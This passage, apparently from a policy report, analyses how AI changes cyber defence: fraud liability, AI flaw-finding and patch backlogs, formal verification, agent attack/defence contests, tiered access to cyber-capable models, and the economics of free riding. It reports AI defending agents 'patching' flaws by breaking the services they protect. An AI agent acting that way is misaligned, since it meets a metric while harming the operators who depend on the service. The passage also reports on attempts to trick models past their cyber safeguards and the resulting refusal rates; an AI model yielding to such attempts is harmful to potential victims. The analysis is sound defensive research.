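UK Finance's figures show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. This rise is compatible with the evaluation because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas the evaluation counts it when the victim paid and includes only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of UK Finance's 2025 cases probably began before the rule took effect. Nobody yet knows whether the rule reduced investment scams, which are the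 most costly type.

### Displacement, inconvenience and carelessness

When one kind of fraud is blocked, criminals can switch to another. British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, as chips spread in the countries where criminals had been using them. Over the same period, cases of remote purchase fraud rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. But total card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent, so the shift to other fraud did not cancel the gain.

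Displacement is a more serious problem for the reimbursement rule. Losses to international APP scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase would offset more than half of the £73 million saving if the rule caused all of it. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

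Payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the measured benefit exceeds the cost by £17–29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracts the whole £39 million increase in international scams, which leaves a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. It still expects a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. This is reasonable but unproven, and the calculation excludes the distress that victims avoid.

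It also leaves out the inconvenience to honest customers. Before the rule, the PSR estimated that delayed payments and other obstacles would cost consumers £6–25 million a year. The evaluation found more interruptions, mostly to risky payments, but use of the UK's instant payment system kept growing. The burden may be heavy for a few people, such as those whose bank repeatedly stops their legitimate transfers.

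The old objection that reimbursement makes people less careful probably doesn't apply to most consumers yet, because only 24% had heard of the rule in January 2025, though it could as awareness grows. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, but this is weak evidence against the objection because some firms said the standard was hard to apply. Firms also rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, although a few suspect more cases than they can prove.

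### Who else could prevent the fraud

Shifting fraud losses to a party speeds adoption most when that party can stop the fraud with a known control. A shop could do this by buying a terminal, and a bank can do it by closing accounts that collect stolen money. A bank has much less influence over a customer who has spent weeks talking to a fake investment adviser and ignores every warning.

UK Finance wants online platforms and telephone companies to share the cost, since 66% of APP cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text. The argument has merit because a platform can remove a fraudulent advert before anyone sees it, though banks would gain from the change. In one trial, sharing the banks' intelligence with a large platform improved its detection of such adverts by 30%. Earlier PSR figures cited by Frontier Economics suggest that 69% of scams but only 30% of losses start on online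 platforms, while calls and texts account for 12% of scams and 31% of losses. Charging platforms alone would therefore miss many of the most expensive scams, including those in which a cloned voice would be most useful. The PSR (2026) planned to begin a formal consultation on the future of its rule in December 2026, but it regulates payment systems and can't make a platform or a telephone company pay.

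## What AI-assisted defence speeds up and what it leaves slow

Liability can make an organisation want a defence sooner. AI can make the defence cheaper and quicker to produce, but it speeds up some tasks far more than others.

Suppose a software maker takes 30 days to find a flaw, 10 to write a fix and 50 to release it, and a customer takes another 43 to install it, for a total of 133 days. (These figures are illustrative, though 43 days is Verizon's median for full patching.) If AI found the flaw and wrote the fix instantly, it would save 40 days, or 30%. Halving the time for release and installation would save 46.5 days.

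The value of those 40 days depends on when attackers learn of the flaw. If they learn of it from the released fix, the customer is exposed for 43 days, however quickly the maker worked. If they knew of it from the start, the maker's faster work cuts the customer's exposure from 133 days to 93. As AI helps more attackers find flaws themselves, it becomes more valuable for defenders to find them early.

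By late 2026 AI was doing much of the early work and far less of the later work.

| Task | What AI does | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Searches whole programs and demonstrates many flaws | Flaws that cause no crash |
| Ranking them | Estimates severity and adds data on exposure | Agreeing with maintainers on what matters |
| Writing fixes | Drafts patches, sometimes within an hour | Review by people who know the program |
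| Testing | Writes tests and some mathematical proofs | Deciding what the program ought to do |
| Delivering fixes | Helps to prepare releases and reports | Coordination with companies that reuse the code |
| Installing fixes | Can check inventories and run updates | Downtime, approvals and old equipment |
| Detecting intrusions | Spots suspicious activity and blocks some attacks | Stopping intruders without stopping the service |

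### Why defenders may gain more from the same models

A company can give an AI model the source code of its own product, along with its design documents and past bug reports. Outsiders often have only the compiled program, which is harder to analyse. This advantage disappears with open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

Software makers can also use AI to search each new version for flaws before releasing it. Flaws caught then never reach customers, so nobody has to install a fix. In an early example from 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the SQLite database program before the affected version was released, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day Google reported it. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

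Defenders also gain if they run out of flaws to find, but it is hard to tell when few are left. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. That search seemed thorough, but it missed many flaws. Soon afterwards, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single Firefox version while testing the stronger Mythos Preview.

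Some kinds of flaw are also harder for AI to recognise. Automated tools can treat a crash as a sign of a flaw, but nothing crashes when an online shop lets one customer open another's invoices. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these flaws logic bugs. It compares four methods of finding them with language models and reports that the simplest ones worked best.

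### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and fix software flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, the systems had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs. The organisers planted most of the flaws so that they could score the results.

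In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws across 63 challenges and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA reports these results, out of 63, as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the final's rates to 77% and 61%, still well above the semifinal's.

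The average patch took 45 minutes. DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 is for one successful task, which could be either a patch or a demonstration that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. Much of that paid for several teams to work on the same flaws, so a single user would probably spend less.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for these, all for Java code, and none for the six flaws in C, which much old and critical software is written in. After the contest, DARPA paid finalists to search important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

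Large companies adopted the technology quickly. Several members of the winning team joined Microsoft, and by May 2026 the company's security engineers were using a flaw-finding system codenamed MDASH (Microsoft, *Defense at AI speed*, 2026). Microsoft also sells tools that rank flaws by whether the affected program is exposed to the internet and handles sensitive data, then generate fixes for developers to check (Microsoft, 2026).

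### Project Glasswing and the queue behind it

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain widely used software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Within a month, most of the original partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the AI model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

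Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that those fixes don't appear in Anthropic's public count. The count covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source software.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
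| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). In May, the security writer Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

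In May this was partly because most of the reports were new, but that explanation is weaker for November. Of the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, 967 (61%) would still have had no known patch more than five months later, even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group. The industry's usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days. There was still a backlog, although some of the 967 were false alarms or flaws that maintainers saw no need to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

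VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker account, based on Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which marks only 217 as fixed. According to the ledger, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and November, while maintainers fixed only 15 more. But the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 patches to 629 over roughly the same period. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had already noted in September that the two records didn't match. By the dashboard's count, patching was slow but had not nearly stopped, as the ledger would suggest.

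VulnCheck also found that the ledger's duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If so, the delay wastes effort and gives attackers time to find the flaw too. The overlap would also be modest evidence that the supply of flaws is limited, since different searches are finding the same ones.

People are the main constraint at each step. By November outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about one in six, and judged 94% of the reviewed flaws to be real. Companies that can fix their own code move much faster because they don't need to persuade a volunteer to do the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a commercial scanning tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

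### Good reports are work too

A maintainer can close a worthless report but has to write, test and release a fix for a real flaw, so AI creates more of this work as it gets better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, and that maintainers now receive high-quality reports where they used to get mostly "slop". Some maintainers have nevertheless asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, a figure that necessarily leaves out flaws that haven't been patched.

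Many of the people doing this work are unpaid. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026 and watched only for emergencies. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software and that the break was meant to make it sustainable. The team had published 34 flaws in September before the break, more than in any previous month.

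Filtering reports helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Supplying fixes with the reports may help more. By late August 2026, Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 possible bugs in 70 codebases, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%) and had yet to decide on another 213. The 23% share is nearly twice Anthropic's November share, but the two efforts covered different projects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

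Anthropic has also begun to offer free scans whose results go to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as suited to projects that already keep up with serious reports. This is sensible, but it means overstretched projects will benefit least.

The early results from curl, the file-transfer tool whose maintainers had stopped paying for reports, are poor. Of 34 published reports from the scanner, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. This is only one project, but it shows why a 94% accuracy rate can mislead. The outside firms count a bug as real even if it affects code that attackers can't normally reach, whereas a maintainer may not consider it a security problem. Models also exaggerate severity. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical,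 while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input within stated limits. It used to take years of expert work, so few projects attempted it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI suits the task because its mistakes do little harm. A small, trusted program checks each proof, and if the AI has invented a step, the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again.

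Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and in the process Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

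The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. This is a much stronger assurance than testing gives. It also helps with the problem that Firefox illustrates, because a proof can establish that no flaws of a certain kind remain, which a search cannot do.

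The security guarantee for these libraries applies only to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design much less common than x86, and it assumes that the mathematical model of the chip and operating system is accurate. It does not cover parts of a library that the tests never use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for one complete x86 program, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

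A more lasting limit is that a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. A proof that the library never crashes would not rule out such a flaw. Someone would have to state precisely which certificates the library should accept, then prove that it accepts no others. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing this kind of specification is now the bottleneck, since AI has made proofs easier to produce.

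A proof also protects only people who run the version it covers, and that version reaches them as slowly as any other fix.

### Agents that defend running systems

AI can also help during an attack. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

The best-known controlled comparison of attack and defence is *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They ran 23 contests between two teams of AI agents. Each team tried to break into the other's systems while patching its own, so there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

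| Measure of success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps the service available | 23.9% |
| Defender also prevents every intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded much more often than attackers when any patch counted as a success. But an agent can close a flaw by breaking the service that contains it, which no hospital or bank would accept. When the service also had to stay available, the defenders' success rate fell by more than half, and its difference from the attackers' rate was no longer statistically significant. Both results held when defenders also had to keep every intruder out. With only 46 attempts on each side, the experiment doesn't show that attackers have the advantage either.

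*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) later cited the experiment as evidence that defending agents "out-patch attackers", which is true only on the loosest measure. The same paper reports that a defending agent contained attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Without the agent, the attacks fully compromised both machines. The result is promising for equipment that owners can't patch, but it covers only two products and comes from a company that develops such agents.

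### Automating the slow tasks

The example at the start of this section assumes that AI leaves release and installation as slow as before. Optimists can fairly reject that assumption. An AI agent could keep the inventory of machines that Equifax lacked, try an update on a copy of a company's system, install it overnight and reverse it if something broke. If such agents cut release to 10 days and installation to 8, and finding and fixing were instant, the total would fall from 133 days to 18. (These figures are also invented.)

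AI can also rewrite old code so that it needs fewer fixes. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, all reviewed by people. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added automatic checks on memory limits. Google said these checks would have prevented attackers from exploiting a flaw they used against iPhones in 2023, as well as most similar flaws in the parts of the code it changed. One update like this could spare customers from having to install many later ones.

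None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, and some of it is already happening outside the largest companies. Maintainers of small open-source projects have accepted AI-assisted fixes, and water utilities and health organisations have joined Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

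Access to a model does not by itself protect a machine, and the public results mostly cover the steps before a fix is installed. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and includes a warning that the fix may not be widely installed. A clinic or a small town is more likely to benefit through a supplier that uses AI to test updates and then, like cPanel, installs them for every customer.

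Administrators also need reason to trust automated installation. In the contests between agents, 14 of the 25 successful patches failed the availability test, which is a good reason to test an AI-written fix on a copy of the system first. Newer models probably do better, but an agent with permission to change every machine could do great damage if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it. An agent also cannot create a maintenance slot for a hospital scanner that is in use all day.

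Faster discovery of vulnerabilities also means more work for organisations that still install updates by hand. By May 2026, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. An organisation that is already slow to patch may therefore fall further behind if it has no more administrators than last year, even as the latest versions of its software become safer.

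## Early access for defenders and what a head start buys

Organisations that patch slowly would be safer with a head start, meaning time to use or prepare for a capability before it is widely available to attackers. AI companies can create one by letting defenders use a new model before attackers have anything as good, and governments can do so by starting to prepare before the model exists.

### Why dangerous capabilities start out scarce

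A new AI capability usually appears first in a few very expensive systems and becomes cheap later. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute this to chips doing more computation per dollar and better algorithms needing less computation for the same performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

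Estimates suggest that computation per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $28 million a year later and $2.2 million after three years, if the rate for image recognition applied to it.

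Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which more people can afford a given capability over time, and a performance effect, in which any given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead, and will probably be the first to discover most dangerous capabilities. The time before malicious actors get the same capability is a "critical period" for building defences. Leading companies could also use their better models to defend against weaker ones, although this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

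A capability can spread much faster than training costs fall, because once one company publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. This helps explain why the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year rather than several years.

### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a period when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some of the preparation uses AI, such as building a new model's abilities into common security software, but much of it involves other work, such as stockpiling protective equipment or helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

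Toner accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but rejects permanent nonproliferation as the answer. A government can keep track of the most advanced models at any given time because few companies can afford to train them. Preventing misuse, however, means restricting a fixed level of capability, which takes fewer resources to reach over time. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

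Toner does support short delays, including the current practice of keeping new models private for months before equivalents are openly available. Her strategy and nonproliferation can therefore call for the same restriction. Permanent nonproliferation requires that restriction to hold indefinitely, while Toner's strategy allows it to lapse, provided the defences are in place by then.

If researchers can forecast a dangerous capability, governments can also begin work before any model has it, which lengthens the buffer. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly or someone finds a way to make existing models much better at hacking. She doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

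### Matching access to the defender

A June 2025 proposal for "differential access" describes how developers could favour defenders when releasing a model with advanced hacking skills. It classifies organisations by how much others depend on them and by how securely and readily they could use AI. It gives top priority to "keystone defenders" such as Microsoft and the large cloud providers, which are important and capable, and to "low-maturity critical actors" such as many energy and water companies, which are important but poorly equipped. Independent security researchers come next because they can find flaws that affect everyone.

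The degree of access depends on the risk. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities, sometimes by publishing the model. For riskier ones, they would check who their customers are and monitor use, and they would deny the most dangerous capabilities to almost everyone. In the strictest case, a government might keep a model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

The least capable critical organisations need services as well as tools. A model that finds flaws is of little use to a power company whose control systems are decades old and whose staff don't know how to run the model. The proposal recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organisations with reasonable security, which could rule out some that most need help. It therefore recommends working through their suppliers, such as equipment makers and companies that monitor other firms' networks, since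 one monitoring company with a better model can protect hundreds of customers.

Finding software flaws may also be the wrong kind of help. In all five attacks on critical infrastructure that the proposal reviews, the main problem was poor set-up, such as a login without a second factor. Three involved no major software flaw. These are only examples, but they match what inspectors found at American water utilities. An AI service that lists a utility's devices and detects unusual traffic might do more good there than one that searches code for flaws.

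### Tiered release in 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing their models in tiers. Anyone can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations and researchers can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's access scheme for security work is called Daybreak.

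| Tier | What it is for | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Testing firms and in-house teams that can document their work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The same for systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Teams with authority to test them, after a review involving the US government |
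| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, responding to attacks, checking patches | Approved people and organisations doing authorised defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research and testing with specialised models | Approved teams whose authorised work requires it |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a two-day target for decisions on Defense Access. Applicants must prove their identity and secure their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access is open only to organisations, and high demand was delaying decisions beyond the two-week target.

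Daybreak Red permits far more than Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through Daybreak Red. Blue therefore adds little offensive help and mainly spares defenders interruptions to ordinary work.

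OpenAI was stricter with Astra, the first model it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It planned to give Astra's advanced security capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and defenders of critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the organisations.

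Both companies also provide models for other firms' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that use Mythos in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies including CrowdStrike and IBM build its models into products and managed services. This arrangement is close to what the 2025 proposal recommended, and a hospital can benefit from it without applying to an AI company for access.

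Tiered release can also lengthen the head start as long as the safeguards on the public model hold, but they are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with filters and monitoring, but a patient attacker can keep trying.

### How much protection fits into 90 days

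The 2025 proposal suggests a standard 90-day window in which major software makers could use a new model to search their own products. Suppose that a defence is ready on the first day of such a window and that 80% of systems will eventually get it. In the adoption model, the share protected when attackers arrive is

0.80 × (1 − 2^(−90/30)) = 70%

if the half-life is 30 days. With a half-life of two years (730 days), it is

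0.80 × (1 − 2^(−90/730)) = 6.6%.

| Half-life of the defence | Protected after a 90-day head start | After 180 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 180 days | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 years | 7% | 13% | 23% |

Systems that get the defence late still benefit, because attackers have 90 fewer days to reach them. Among systems that eventually adopt it, the 90-day head start cuts average exposure from 43 days to 5 when the half-life is 30 days, but only from 1,053 days to 967 when the half-life is two years.

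A 90-day delay can therefore be long enough for browsers but of almost no use for pumps. Browsers update themselves, so most users could have the fixes well before the delay ended. Utilities that replace 5% of their pump controllers a year would replace 1.2% in that time. A utility would do better to spend the 90 days taking its controllers off the internet. If that measure had a half-life of 180 days, it would reach 23% of systems.

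These figures are generous because they assume the defence is ready on day 0. In the earlier example of a software maker, AI found the flaw and wrote the fix instantly, but release still took 50 days. That would leave 40 days for installation, during which the fix would reach 48% of systems with a 30-day half-life and 3% of those with a two-year half-life.

An early forecast can help slowly adopted defences more than restricting the model does. If operators started work a year before the capability appeared and then had another 180 days, a defence with a two-year half-life would reach 32% of systems instead of 13%. But they would have to spend money on a threat that nobody had demonstrated yet.

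### Who has to wait

Early access gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors as well as attackers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. An article in Lawfare adds that managed access delays a model's other benefits and makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims about the model.

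Small organisations can now get approval more easily than when Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. By September 2026, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had access to Daybreak, and OpenAI has promised to approve every verified US government body, including local and tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue at half price. However, a town where two or three people run all the public services may have nobody to use it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the US government has prioritised restricting models over helping infrastructure operators, and calls for tools, services and guidance as soon as possible.

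The best reply to this objection is that an organisation can benefit from other people's early access. When a maintainer fixes a widely used library, everyone who installs the new version is protected. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that maintainers accepted 458 of the 661 patches (69%) from Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' count of accepted fixes probably includes many of these accepted patches.

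This reply is strong for a clinic whose browser and website update automatically. It is much weaker for a clinic waiting for a scanner's manufacturer to adopt the corrected library, and it does not address the risk from default passwords.

### Leaks and interruptions

Early access can leak. Fortune (2026) describes a report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

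Giving more defenders early access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking access during the head start (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. A developer can cut off a stolen login but can't recall stolen weights. Products that give customers only a patch or an alert also leave less to steal, which makes them a good way to reach organisations with weak security.

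Defenders can also lose access for reasons outside their control. *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US export controls took Anthropic's two most capable models offline worldwide in June 2026, and that the government reversed the decision less than three weeks later. An interruption of that length would use up about a fifth of a 90-day head start, while attackers who relied on open-weight models would be unaffected.

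### A head start has to pay for work

A head start is useful only if someone uses it to install defences. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) acknowledges that access to a model helps only if defenders have the training and support to use it. OpenAI has started a pilot that gives local governments and water utilities guided training and practical help along with the model. After the July attacks on American water systems, it also offered affected states and utilities access, technical assistance and up to $1 million in free credits. OpenAI says teams used this support to check their code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while water service continued.

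The company has committed $1 billion to the wider programme and aims to use it up within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the support consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. This can help a utility find weaknesses and plan repairs, but it doesn't buy a new controller or pay an operator's wages during the replacement. Even if every utility started at once, a defence with a two-year half-life would reach only 13% of them in those six months.

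## Why too little is spent on shared defences, and who could pay

Organisations that own vulnerable equipment often have little reason to pay to protect it. A well-managed utility can correctly calculate that a defence would cost it more than it would save, decide against it, and leave its customers far worse off.

### Losses that fall on other people

When an organisation leaves a system insecure, much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call such a side effect an externality. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, compares it to air pollution. In an example from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website.

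Companies do pay for some of the harm. Murphy and Stone note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that Equifax paid at least $380 million to compensate users after its 2017 breach, and that its chief executive left. That is about $2.60 for each of the 148 million people whose records the attackers took. Companies are rarely liable for the full costs to consumers, so they may rationally leave those costs out of their security budgets.

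Buyers also struggle to tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson and Moore explain the consequences with George Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security can't charge more for it, because customers have no reason to believe its claims. AI tools that test products cheaply could help buyers judge, but a small hospital would still need someone to run them.

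Some defences are also public goods, which people can use without paying and without using them up. If one company pays to have a free software library checked for flaws, its competitors get the safer version too. Each company would rather let another pay, which economists call free riding.

Higher spending doesn't help much if the wrong party bears the loss. For years, American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure. According to Anderson and Moore, the British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that spending is an unreliable measure of a defence.

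### Total effort, the weakest member and the best one

The damage from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* takes three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983 and applies them to computer security. Protection may depend on everyone's total effort, the weakest member's effort or the best member's effort.

Suppose two companies rely on a shared system. If it fails, the larger company loses $100 million and the smaller one $20 million. Each unit of effort costs either company $10 million, and x units give the system a 1 − e^(−x) chance of working. (The figures are invented, but the method is Varian's.)

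| Protection depends on | Varian's picture | A real defence of this kind | Chance of working if each company decides alone | Chance if they maximise their joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A wall whose strength is the sum of the builders' work | Searching a shared open-source library for flaws | 90% | 92% |
| Weakest member | A wall that is only as good as its lowest point | Screening DNA orders, or authenticating calls across several networks | 50% | 83% |
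| Best effort | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Writing a patch or inventing a vaccine | 90% | 92% |

Each company adds effort until another unit would cost more than it saves. The larger company reaches this point at 2.3 units, which gives the system a 90% chance of working. The smaller one would stop at 0.7 units, which gives a 50% chance. If the system's reliability depends on total effort, the larger company does all the work and the smaller one free-rides. If it depends on whichever company does the least, the larger company gains nothing by doing more than the smaller one, so both stop at 0.7 units.

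Free riding on total effort does little harm with only two companies, but much more as the number of companies grows. If 100 companies each stood to lose $20 million, acting alone they would still reach only 50% protection, although 99.5% would be best for the group. Widely used open-source software is close to this case, because thousands of companies depend on code that a few volunteers maintain.

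In the weakest-member case, 50% is the best result the companies can reach separately. They could also get stuck at any lower level, because neither gains by moving first. To reach 83%, the smaller company would have to spend another $11 million to save itself $6.7 million, so it would refuse. The larger company would also spend $11 million but save $33 million, so it could cover the smaller one's $4.3 million shortfall and still gain $18 million.

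A funder should therefore treat DNA screening and software patches differently. For screening, it should help the suppliers least willing or able to screen, since funding the best ones achieves little. For a patch, it should pay whoever can write a good one most cheaply. Getting the patch installed then requires a different kind of help, because each system owner has to install it separately.

Varian also adds an attacker to the model. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to its stake, which is what the defender could lose or the attacker could gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to put in all the effort it can, and the attacker keeps up the pressure. By making attacks cheaper, AI could therefore move a defender abruptly from modest spending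 to its limit. An organisation that ignores other people's losses reaches that point sooner, because its own stake is smaller. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which real defenders often don't.

### A control worth $460,000 that nobody buys

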